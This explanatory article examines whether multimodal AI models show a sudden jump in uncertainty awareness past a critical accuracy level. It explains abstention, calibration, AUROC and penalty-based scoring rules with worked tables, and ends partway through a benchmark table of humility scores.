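# Do larger multimodal models show a sudden jump in uncertainty awareness past a critical accuracy level?

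## What does it mean for a multimodal model to be aware of its uncertainty?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, video or audio as well as text. Most evidence about these models' errors concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones, and some users cannot check them. For example, a blind person who photographs a medicine bottle to ask about the dose has to rely on the model's answer. Researchers therefore study uncertainty awareness, a model's ability to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong and act on that, for instance by replying "I don't know".

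One hypothesis is that this ability stays weak as models grow larger and more accurate, then rises steeply once accuracy passes a critical level. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what one measures, because the term "uncertainty awareness" covers several quantities that do not always change together.

### A limit of the model or a limit of the question

A user might show a model a photograph of a red bus parked outside a stone church. If the user asks what colour the bus is, a capable model should answer correctly, so "I don't know" is a bad reply. If the user asks what the driver ate for breakfast, "I don't know" is the only good reply, because nothing in the picture indicates the answer. If the user asks which church it is, someone who knows the building could name it from the picture, but the model may not be able to. "I don't know" is a good reply to that question only if the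 model doesn't recognise the church.

*MM-SAP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark along these lines, with 400 questions about basic visual facts, 350 that require knowledge of things like landmarks and brands, and 400 about things outside the picture. Each question has a refusal among its five options. On the knowledge questions, a refusal earns credit only if the model really lacked the answer, which the benchmark checks by asking again without the refusal option. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model, was much better at recognizing that a picture lacked the answer than at recognizing gaps in its own knowledge. It declined 77% of the questions about things outside the picture. On the knowledge questions, it failed to pick the right answer 36% of the time but gave a justified refusal only 12% of the time.

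*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these data uncertainty and model uncertainty, and reports a similar gap in text-only models. The paper scores each skill from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On knowledge-heavy questions, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 at flagging defective questions and 4.0 at flagging its own limits.

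*Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides uncertainty differently, into epistemic (from a lack of information) and aleatoric (from inherent unpredictability). It classes a picture with the relevant object erased as epistemic, which under Ren and colleagues' definition would count as data uncertainty. It is simpler to ask whether the limit lies in the model or in the question. This matters for the hypothesis about accuracy because a better model recognises more churches and so has fewer reasons to decline such questions, while the breakfast question remains unanswerable however good the model gets.

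### Ten answers, three models

Suppose three models each answer the same ten answerable questions and attach a confidence to every answer. The models report the same ten confidences and differ only in which answers are right.

| Confidence | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | right | right |
| 0.90 | right | right | right |
| 0.85 | right | wrong | right |
| 0.80 | wrong | right | wrong |
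| 0.75 | right | right | wrong |
| 0.70 | right | right | wrong |
| 0.60 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0.55 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 0.50 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0.40 | wrong | right | wrong |
| **Forced accuracy** | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| **Calibration error** | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Discrimination (AUROC)** | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Forced accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right when it must answer all of them. Model A gets six of ten.

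Abstention means declining to answer. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) describes an abstaining model as two functions. One produces an answer, and the other compares a confidence score with a threshold to decide whether to release it. With the threshold at 0.65, Model A answers six questions and abstains on four. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 60%. Its risk, the error rate among the answers it gives, is one in six, or 17%, compared with 40% when it answered every question. Three of the four abstentions were appropriate because the withheld answers were wrong, but one (at 0.55) withheld a right answer. Lowering the threshold increases coverage but usually increases risk too. The paper's best models were over 70% accurate on a standard set of visual questions, but when they used their own output probabilities to decide when to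 abstain, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions at a risk of 1%.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers. If we split Model A's ten answers at a confidence of 0.65, the upper six have an average confidence of 0.825 and 83% are right, so they are almost perfectly calibrated. The lower four have an average confidence of 0.51, but only one is right. The expected calibration error is therefore 0.11.

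Discrimination depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Model A's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, so its AUROC is 0.83.

Model B is the most accurate of the three, but its confidence scores are useless for finding its errors. Withholding its four least confident answers only lowers its error rate from 20% to 17%, because three of those four answers were right. Model C gets seven questions wrong, but it is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. With a confidence threshold of 0.82, it would answer only three questions, all correctly. Yet it is also the worst calibrated of the three. *Measuring (some aspects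 of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme case of an agent that reports 100% confidence whenever it is right and 99% whenever it is wrong, which has perfect discrimination and terrible calibration. The opposite mistake, assuming that good calibration means good discrimination, is easier to make, since A and B have almost the same calibration error.

Real models show contrasts nearly as stark. On reasoning problems, Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 38.1% of the answerable ones and scored 80.6 at flagging its own limits. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of Qwen3-8B that writes out long reasoning before it answers, solved 80.0% and scored 0.0. The non-thinking version solved 78.9% and scored 84.8, so the difference in scores had little to do with accuracy. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning makes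 a model strongly presume that a solution exists and then attribute its failures to the question. Yet *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks an earlier reasoning release of Qwen3-235B among the best text models for the quality of its uncertainty estimates, ahead of models about 15 points more accurate. The two studies used different tasks and looked for uncertainty in different places.

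### Where the uncertainty shows

An evaluator can look for signs that a model is aware of its uncertainty in three main ways. A language model builds its reply from tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every candidate token at each step, so an evaluator with access to these probabilities can treat them as confidence. The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence, such as "80%", or give it the option to decline to answer and see whether it does.

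*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence, abstention and token probabilities on twelve open vision-language models. Stated confidence and abstention both reached an average AUROC of 0.60. About 81% of the usable stated confidences were at the maximum value, whether the answer was right or wrong. Token probabilities also reached 0.60 at the low-randomness setting the models used to answer, and 0.67 in a second, more random pass. A hybrid method reached 0.71 by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true, and reading the probability of the token for "true". Sampling many replies and measuring how far their meanings diverged reached 0.74, but took eleven times as much computation as a single answer. So the same models can look barely better than chance or moderately good, depending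 on the method.

The gap can be wider within a single model. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B on photographs of food. On images washed out by glare, where the model was 87% accurate, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.91 for token probability. The study's main comparison, 0.49 against 0.92 on clean images, is less reliable than it appears, because the model got 99% of about 100 images right and the figures therefore rest on a single error. Neither measure reflected the full effect of severe low light, which cut accuracy from 99% to 22% but lowered average confidence by less than six points on both.

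Abstention is the most visible of the signals and the easiest to change. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, made 1,404 pairs of test items from simulated physics videos, with one answerable and one unanswerable item in each pair. In half of the pairs, one video shows the outcome of an event, and the other hides it behind a wall or stops too early to show it. In the other half, the video stays the same and only the question changes, to one that the video cannot settle. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 30% of the unanswerable items. With a prompt that told it to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on 83%. Its accuracy on the answerable videos was 72% with both prompts, and needless abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, report a similar increase for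 Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1% to 42% of unanswerable questions, after they added a warning about the consequences of wrong answers. Training can also raise refusals to nearly 100%, according to *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), but some of the resulting replies both refuse and attempt an answer.

A raw abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, checks this for GPT-5, which had declined 260 image questions when the image was missing. When told to guess on them, it got 25% right, compared with about 20% expected by chance, so it had declined questions it could answer only slightly better than chance.

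### The claim, by accuracy and by size

The claim is that below some level of forced accuracy, models show little uncertainty awareness, at a roughly constant level, and that above it awareness climbs steeply. A plot of awareness against accuracy would then look like a mirrored L. The claim could also mean that the jump comes at a certain number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model, and the usual measure of its size), whatever the accuracy.

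Within a model family, meaning models of several sizes released together and trained in a similar way, accuracy tends to rise with size, so a plot of one family cannot show whether uncertainty awareness depends on accuracy or on size. The two possibilities predict different results when accuracy changes but size does not. If awareness depends on accuracy, a new 8-billion-parameter model that passes the critical level should have the awareness that its predecessor of the same size lacked, and a single model should show good awareness on an easy benchmark and poor awareness on a hard one. If awareness depends on size, neither should happen.

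Text-only research offers precedents for separating model size from accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) defines a sudden ability by how well a model predicts text in training rather than by its parameter count. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) holds accuracy fixed by comparing three model sizes only on questions where all three gave the same answer. The larger models' confidence was a worse match for whether their answers were correct. The comparison covers only three models, and questions on which they all agree are probably either very easy or very hard, but the design is the right one for separating the effect of size from that of accuracy.

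In Seifi and colleagues' results, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter InternVL model rose from 57.3% to 67.4% between two generations. The coverage it could reach at a risk of 20%, averaged over three methods, rose from 0.36 to 0.52, but its AUROC changed by no more than 0.01 on any of the three. Coverage rose because the model had more right answers to release, not because it was better at separating them from wrong ones. Even a model that ranks its answers perfectly can cover at most a/(1 − r) of the questions, where a is its accuracy and r the permitted risk.

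Composite scores have the same weakness, including those that subtract points for wrong answers. Pramono and colleagues multiply accuracy by the difference between a model's abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable items. With an ordinary prompt, that difference was about 27 percentage points for Qwen3-VL 8B and 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's composite score was still 40% higher (0.199 against 0.142), almost entirely because it was more accurate. A bend in such a score is therefore not evidence that awareness changed in the same way.

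A real jump would require discrimination or appropriate abstention to change abruptly, and near the same accuracy in more than one model family. Appropriate abstention here means declining more often on questions a model cannot answer, but no more often on those it can, under one fixed prompt. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) reports better calibrated confidence in the larger models of three vision-language families, which is what we would expect if awareness improved steadily. Some rise in AUROC may simply result from higher accuracy, since, as Servajean and Servajean point out, a model that does better at a task has more information from which to judge its own answers. They recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology that allows for this, but it applies to two-choice tasks, and most multimodal benchmarks are not of that kind. Awareness also need not rise with accuracy, since the survey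 *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which long reasoning improved models' answers but made them worse at judging which were right.

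## Why does a score that rewards abstention bend upward as accuracy rises?

Some benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtract λ points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, scores can stay flat at first and then rise steeply as model accuracy increases, even if all the models are equally good at recognising their own errors. The bend follows from the scoring arithmetic, which also predicts where it should occur.

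### The break-even accuracy

An answer with probability p of being right scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to (1 + λ)p − λ. Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if p is above λ/(1 + λ), the break-even accuracy. This is 50% when the penalty λ is 1, 75% when it is 3 and 90% when it is 9. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input.

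Now take a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Every answer it gives has the same chance of being right, namely its forced accuracy, a. It can answer everything and score (1 + λ)a − λ, or abstain on everything and score 0. Answering a random portion of the questions gives something in between. Its best possible score is therefore

max(0, (1 + λ)a − λ).

The score plotted against accuracy is an exact L-shaped curve with its corner at the break-even accuracy. With a penalty of 1, models that are 30%, 40% and 50% accurate all score 0, while models that are 60% and 80% accurate score 0.2 and 0.6. All five have an AUROC of 0.5, so none has any uncertainty awareness.

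The steepness of the line depends on how the score is scaled. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent rule that gives nothing for a wrong answer and t = λ/(1 + λ) for an abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where τ is again the break-even accuracy. All three rules favour the same decisions and put the corner in the same place. But for a break-even accuracy of 90%, the line beyond the corner has a slope of 10 under the penalty rule and 1 under the other two, so a steep climb can come from the scoring formula rather than from the models.

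### A curve that steepens while awareness stays the same

Most real models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent. To see how this affects the curve, suppose that at every level of accuracy, a model's confidence follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and a variance of 1 in both cases. Its AUROC is then always 0.76.

The model needs a cutoff above which it should answer. At a confidence of x, the bell curve for right answers is e^(x − ½) times as high as the one for wrong answers. The odds that an answer is right before anyone looks at its confidence are a/(1 − a), so afterwards they are that figure multiplied by e^(x − ½). Answering pays when the odds exceed λ, which puts the best cutoff at

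x* = ½ + ln(λ(1 − a)/a).

The model then releases a share Φ(1 − x*) of its right answers and Φ(−x*) of its wrong ones, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Its score is a·Φ(1 − x*) − λ(1 − a)·Φ(−x*).

For example, a model that is 40% accurate, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, should use a cutoff of 0.91. It releases 54% of its right answers and 18% of its wrong ones, and scores 0.4 × 0.54 − 0.6 × 0.18, or about 0.11. The table gives results for other accuracies and the scores of models with no discrimination and with perfect discrimination.

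| Forced accuracy | Questions answered (AUROC 0.76, λ = 1) | Score, AUROC 0.50, λ = 1 | Score, AUROC 0.76, λ = 1 | Score, AUROC 1.00, λ = 1 | Score, AUROC 0.76, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 17% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 32% | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 68% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
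| 70% | 83% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 94% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

With an AUROC of 0.76 and a penalty of 1, going from 20% to 30% accuracy adds 0.03 to the score, while going from 70% to 80% adds 0.17. The gain is larger at high accuracy because the model answers more often. At 20% accuracy it abstains on almost everything, so if training turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model will probably still abstain and the score will not change. At 80% accuracy it gives 97% of its right answers and 81% of its wrong ones, so the same improvement usually gains a point and avoids losing one.

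The upward bend does not depend on the bell curves. Any policy that releases a share h of a model's right answers and a share f of its wrong ones scores a·h − λ(1 − a)·f, which is a straight line in accuracy a. If discrimination is fixed, the same policies are available at every accuracy, so the best score at each accuracy is the highest of these lines. The maximum of a set of straight lines can bend upward but never downward. The best score is a straight line only when discrimination is perfect, in which case it equals accuracy.

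The table also shows that the bend is sharpest for models with no awareness. At an AUROC of 0.76, the curve steepens gradually, and does so fastest around the break-even accuracy. A sharp corner at that accuracy would therefore be a reason to suspect that the models on both sides of it have little ability to spot their own errors, which is nearly the opposite of the hypothesis.

The steep part of the curve is also a poor place to look for awareness. Raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 adds 0.19 points to the score at 50% accuracy, but only 0.01 at 20% or 80%. Dividing the gain by the largest gain that perfect discrimination would allow does not correct for this. The result is 7% at 20% accuracy, 38% at 50% and 7% at 80%, so awareness would still appear to rise and then fall when it has not changed.

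In practice discrimination may well improve with accuracy. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found a correlation of 0.83 between the two across 14 text-only models. Falcon 7B (29% accurate, AUROC 0.52) and GPT-4 Turbo (87% accurate, AUROC 0.86) were at the extremes. Yet a penalty of 1 would largely hide the difference in discrimination. If we put these figures into the bell-curve model, Falcon 7B scores 0.00 and GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.75. If both had an AUROC of 0.76, they would score 0.04 and 0.74.

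Some results from recent models lie close to the constant-discrimination curve. Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 short factual questions, once telling them never to abstain and once using a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

| Model | Forced accuracy | Score at λ = 1 | Score predicted for AUROC 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
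| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Gemini's score is more than twice that of any other model, but the gap can be explained without a difference in awareness. Four models, three of them bunched together, are too few to establish that discrimination is equal across them, and better discrimination combined with a badly chosen cutoff could produce the same scores. Still, someone who saw only the scores might conclude that something had changed between 50% and 71% accuracy.

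### How other composite scores behave

Benchmark designers have combined accuracy and abstention in several other ways, and not all produce the same shape. In the table below, a is accuracy, h is the share of right answers released and f is the share of wrong answers released, as before. The table also uses u for the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and s for the average size of a prediction set, explained below.

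| Score | Formula | Shape when awareness is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty score | a·h − λ(1 − a)·f | Bends upward unless discrimination is perfect |
| Effective Reliability | Average of: credit earned if the answer is at least partly right, −c if it is wholly wrong, 0 for an abstention | Bends upward, with the corner further left |
| Dual accuracy | Share of matched pairs with both halves correct; a·u if the halves are independent | Straight |
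| Uncertainty-aware accuracy | a·h + α(1 − a)(1 − f) | Can fall and then rise |
| Certainty-aware accuracy | a·h − α·a(1 − h) | Straight for a fixed h |
| nAUPC | Average of the previous two scores' product, for α from 0 to 1 | Bends upward even with perfect discrimination |
| Accuracy over set size | a/s | Bends upward if s shrinks as a rises |

Whitehead and colleagues designed **Effective Reliability** for visual questions that ten people have answered. An answer earns full credit if enough of those people also gave it, and partial credit if only a few did. A wholly wrong answer loses c points, where c is set to 1, 10 or 100. They choose the confidence cutoff that gives the best score on a separate set of questions, and they prove that a model's score equals its ordinary accuracy if it abstains exactly when it would be wholly wrong.

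Apart from the partial credit, this is the penalty score, and it bends for the same reason. Partial credit reduces a model's measured accuracy without triggering the penalty, so the corner moves lower. For instance, if the answers that earn any credit earn 0.8 on average and c = 1, the break-even accuracy is 44% rather than 50%.

In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) took multiple-choice questions about images and made an unsolvable version of each by removing the right option, swapping in answers to some other question, or swapping the image. Their dual accuracy is the share of these pairs for which a model both answers the original correctly and declines the unsolvable version. A model's dual accuracy therefore can't exceed its accuracy on the originals.

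If success on one half of a pair is independent of success on the other, dual accuracy is a·u, where a is accuracy on the solvable versions and u is the share of unsolvable versions the model declines. If a model family always declined half of the unsolvable versions, its score would rise linearly with accuracy, with a slope of one half. If u always equaled a, the score would be a², or 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64 at accuracies of 20%, 50% and 80%. This curve bends upward even though both of its components improve at a steady rate. The composite that Pramono and colleagues use for physics videos, accuracy multiplied by a difference in abstention rates, has the same property.

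Miyai and colleagues' procedure also bends the score upward, because a model passes a question only if it succeeds with the options in every rotated order. If a model had an independent 70% chance of success with each of four orders, it would pass 24% of questions. With a 90% chance, it would pass 66%. Real attempts at the same question are not independent, so the actual effect is milder.

Changing the prompt can also make u jump. When Miyai and colleagues added "None of the above" to the options, the dual accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, rose from 0.6% to 38.8% on questions with the right option removed. Even a clean result would not show whether a model recognizes its own limits, because this kind of test covers clear flaws in the input and not gaps in the model's knowledge (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025, *CLIP-UP*).

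*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trains text-only models to add an "I don't know" marker to answers they are unsure of. The models still give an answer, so an evaluator can check whether the doubt was justified. Uncertainty-aware accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer without the marker and α points for a wrong answer with it.

This equals the penalty score with λ = α, plus α(1 − a). The extra term falls as accuracy rises, because a weak model has more errors to flag and can get most of its score from flagging them. With α = 1, the bell-curve model from the previous section scores 0.81 at 20% accuracy, 0.69 at 50% and 0.81 at 80%. Plotted against accuracy, these scores form a U, whereas the penalty score for the same models starts flat and then rises steeply.

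To discourage needless doubt, the paper pairs the penalty score with certainty-aware accuracy, which deducts α points for each right answer that carries the marker. It then multiplies the two scores and averages the product over values of α from 0 to 1 to get nAUPC (normalised area under the product curve). A model with accuracy a that flags all of its errors and nothing else gets a(1 + a)/2, which is 0.12 at 20% accuracy, 0.38 at 50% and 0.72 at 80%. So nAUPC, unlike the penalty score, bends upward as accuracy rises even if every model's awareness is perfect.

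**Accuracy over set size.** Another approach measures uncertainty by counting the options a model can't rule out. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, gave text-only models questions with six options and used conformal prediction. In the simpler of their two versions, they recorded the probability the model gave to the right option on each of a set of practice questions, then found the level that this probability reached about 90% of the time. The prediction set for a new question contains every option that reaches that level, and a larger set means more uncertainty.

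Dividing accuracy by the average set size gives a single score. Multiplying that score by a constant, for example to reflect the number of options, would not change its shape. A model with no information needs 5.4 of the six options on average to include the right one 90% of the time. Suppose the set size falls in a straight line, from 5.4 at chance accuracy (17%) to 1 at an accuracy of 90%. The score is then 0.07 at 30% accuracy, 0.15 at 50%, 0.32 at 70% and 0.90 at 90%. It bends more sharply than the penalty score because it divides a steadily rising number by a steadily falling one. Real models may not follow this path, since Ye and colleagues found that some of the more accurate models had larger sets.

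### The guessing floor

Multiple-choice questions add a bend at chance accuracy. With four options, a model that guesses every answer at random is still right 25% of the time. If a model can correctly answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its forced accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4.

With a penalty of 1, a model that can perfectly distinguish the answers it knows from its guesses should abstain whenever it would have to guess, because a 25% chance of being right is below the break-even accuracy of 50%. Its score is then k, the share of questions it knows, which equals (4a − 1)/3 and rises in a straight line from 0 at an accuracy a of 25%. If the plot also includes models at or below chance that abstain on everything, they form a flat section, and the corner is at 25% rather than 50%.

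Guessing also affects AUROC, which is otherwise the better measure of awareness. Lucky guesses count as right answers, but no confidence signal could identify them in advance. The model is perfectly aware of what it knows throughout, yet its AUROC rises from 0.50 at 25% accuracy, where all its right answers are lucky, to 0.75 at 40% and 0.93 at 70%. Falcon 7B's AUROC of 0.52 may partly reflect the same effect, since its accuracy was close to chance on several of the multiple-choice tests.

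The distortion is largest just above chance, where a few points of accuracy can make AUROC climb quickly. Open-ended questions largely avoid it.

### Whether models follow the scoring rule

The curves so far assume the best cutoff for the penalty. A model that answers every question scores (1 + λ)a − λ at accuracy a. This is a straight line with no flat section or bend, and it falls below zero when accuracy is below the break-even point. Whether a benchmark plot shows an L therefore depends partly on whether models abstain when the scoring rule makes it worthwhile. The available tests of this behavior use text-only models.

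*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested eleven leading models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompts stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100, allowed the models to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, so these models would have scored far higher by abstaining on every question.

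Kalai and colleagues found that models responded more to a stated penalty. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 when the model was not told about the penalty to 0.18 when it was, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Models generally abstained more as the stated penalty increased, but not enough to keep any of the four from scoring below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The two studies used different models, questions and instructions, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains the gap in their results.

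The wording of the instructions alone can greatly change how often models abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a break-even accuracy of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line, raising the break-even accuracy from 50% to 90% made almost no difference (93% against 92%). Without it, the same increase made them abstain slightly less.

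Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that number with the one in the rule. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the rule and 1 means following it exactly. Poor knowledge of their own errors therefore cannot fully explain why they failed to follow the rule.

One of Moon's larger models shows how this could mislead someone looking for an effect of size. At a penalty of 3, all 12 small models scored below zero, while OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33. On a plot, scores would rise from below the break-even line for the small models to well above it for OLMo 2 32B. But the larger model scored better without adjusting to the rule, since it didn't abstain more when the break-even accuracy was higher. It abstained on 40% of the questions when the break-even accuracy was 50%, and on 37% when it was 90%.

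#### Habits that look like a threshold

If models do not adapt to the penalty, their scores depend on how often they happen to abstain. Kalai and colleagues' results for two smaller OpenAI models are an extreme example. When told to answer everything, GPT-5-mini got 22% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20%. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions and o4-mini declined 3%. With a penalty of 1, these two models of almost equal accuracy would score −0.05 and −0.56.

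Ordinary accuracy would have hidden this, because it counts abstentions as failures. Without the instruction to answer every question, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 16% and o4-mini's was 21%. Plotting such figures on the horizontal axis moves cautious models to the left, towards the flat part of the curve. Forced accuracy avoids the problem but requires a separate run.

Habits of this kind can create an L-shaped curve when the weaker models in a plot also abstain more. Suppose two models with accuracies of 30% and 40% answer one question in ten, chosen at random, and two models with accuracies of 60% and 80% answer everything. None of the four has any awareness of its errors. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, their scores are −0.04, −0.02, 0.20 and 0.60, which looks like a threshold near 50%.

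Re-scoring the same replies with a penalty of 3 gives the four models −0.18, −0.14, −0.60 and 0.20, so the apparent threshold becomes a dip. Differences in how often models abstain can also reverse a ranking. Ravikumar applied a penalty of 1 to published results for eight models on the same factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy but came sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. A system that abstained on every question would have outscored all eight, because none was right on more than 47% of the questions it attempted.

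Training can change these habits without changing a model's size. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. When they scored the copies with a penalty of 20, the one trained with no penalty got −2.36 and the one trained with a penalty of 10 got 0.56. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on every puzzle. A single model trained to read the penalty from its prompt responded only weakly to it.

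An evaluator can apply a confidence cutoff afterwards instead of relying on the model's own decisions about when to abstain, as Whitehead and colleagues do. Plaut and colleagues found that 20 labelled questions were enough to choose a useful cutoff for text-only models. But a cutoff may not transfer to other questions. When Moon calibrated confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the calibration to another set with more obscure subjects, the models scored worse at a break-even accuracy of 75% than if they had abstained on everything.

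When the evaluator sets the cutoff, changing the penalty tests whether a bend comes from the scoring rule or from the models. If it comes from the scoring rule, the steepening should shift towards the new break-even accuracy once the evaluator has chosen new cutoffs, as it does between the λ = 1 and λ = 3 columns of the table above. A critical accuracy level in the models themselves would stay the same whatever the penalty, and would also appear in AUROC, which does not depend on the penalty.

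## Do published multimodal benchmarks show an L-shaped curve?

Several published benchmarks give enough detail to check the hypothesis of an L-shaped curve. They report how accurate each model is and how well it declines questions or rejects wrong options. If the hypothesis is right, the second measure should jump at some level of accuracy, rather than rise steadily or follow no clear pattern. On one large benchmark it appears to jump at an accuracy of about 78%, but the jump largely disappears once we allow for how readily each model rejects the options. The other benchmarks show bends in different places or none at all.

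### A bend at 78% accuracy

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents 22,831 multiple-choice questions about the objects in photographs, their attributes and the relations between them. Each question has four specific options and "None of the above", which is correct for 14.6% of the questions. The October 2026 revision gives results for 27 models.

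Their humility score is the average of two percentages: how often a model picks "None of the above" when it should, and how often it avoids that option when it should. A model that never picks the option or picks it at random scores 50. The formula doesn't multiply by accuracy or penalize wrong answers, so the break-even calculation in the previous section can't produce a bend in this score.

The table orders the models by their accuracy on questions where one of the specific options is right. The benchmark's overall accuracy would be a poor measure because it includes the questions where "None of the above" is right, so it overlaps with the humility score.

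| Model | Accuracy (%) | Picks "None" when it should (%) | Picks "None" when it shouldn't (%) | Humility score | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight-V | 35.6 | 17 | 14.4 | 51 | 0.53 |
| Cambrian | 53.9 | 65 | 28.6 | 68 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3 | 66.2 | 20 | 2.9 | 59 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 70.5 | 12 | 1.3 | 55 | 0.77 |
| Ovis-2 | 70.9 | 33 | 12.8 | 60 | 0.69 |
| VILA1.5 | 71.1 | 13 | 0.6 | 56 | 0.84 |
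| Pixtral | 71.4 | 39 | 8.2 | 65 | 0.78 |
| R1-Onevision | 72.2 | 37 | 7.7 | 65 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-Next | 73.8 | 15 | 1.5 | 57 | 0.79 |
| Mulberry | 74.3 | 19 | 2.4 | 58 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 74.7 | 27 | 4.3 | 61 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 74.7 | 10 | 0.6 | 55 | 0.81 |
| Idefics3 | 75.2 | 28 | 2.6 | 63 | 0.83 |
| Visionary-R1 | 75.7 | 34 | 4.1 | 65 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | 75.9 | 17 | 1.0 | 58 | 0.83 |
| Molmo-D | 76.9 | 11 | 0.5 | 55 | 0.83 |
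| R1-VL | 77.0 | 20 | 2.2 | 59 | 0.80 |
| InternVL3 | 78.3 | 23 | 1.5 | 61 | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.3 | 38 | 2.8 | 67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 38 | 3.1 | 68 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 78.6 | 43 | 4.2 | 70 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.6 | 47 | 6.0 | 71 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.7 | 38 | 3.2 | 67 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 79.0 | 32 | 3.2 | 65 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.8 | 52 | 4.9 | 74 | 0.89 |
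| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6 | 52 | 4.7 | 74 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.0 | 35 | 1.6 | 67 | 0.89 |

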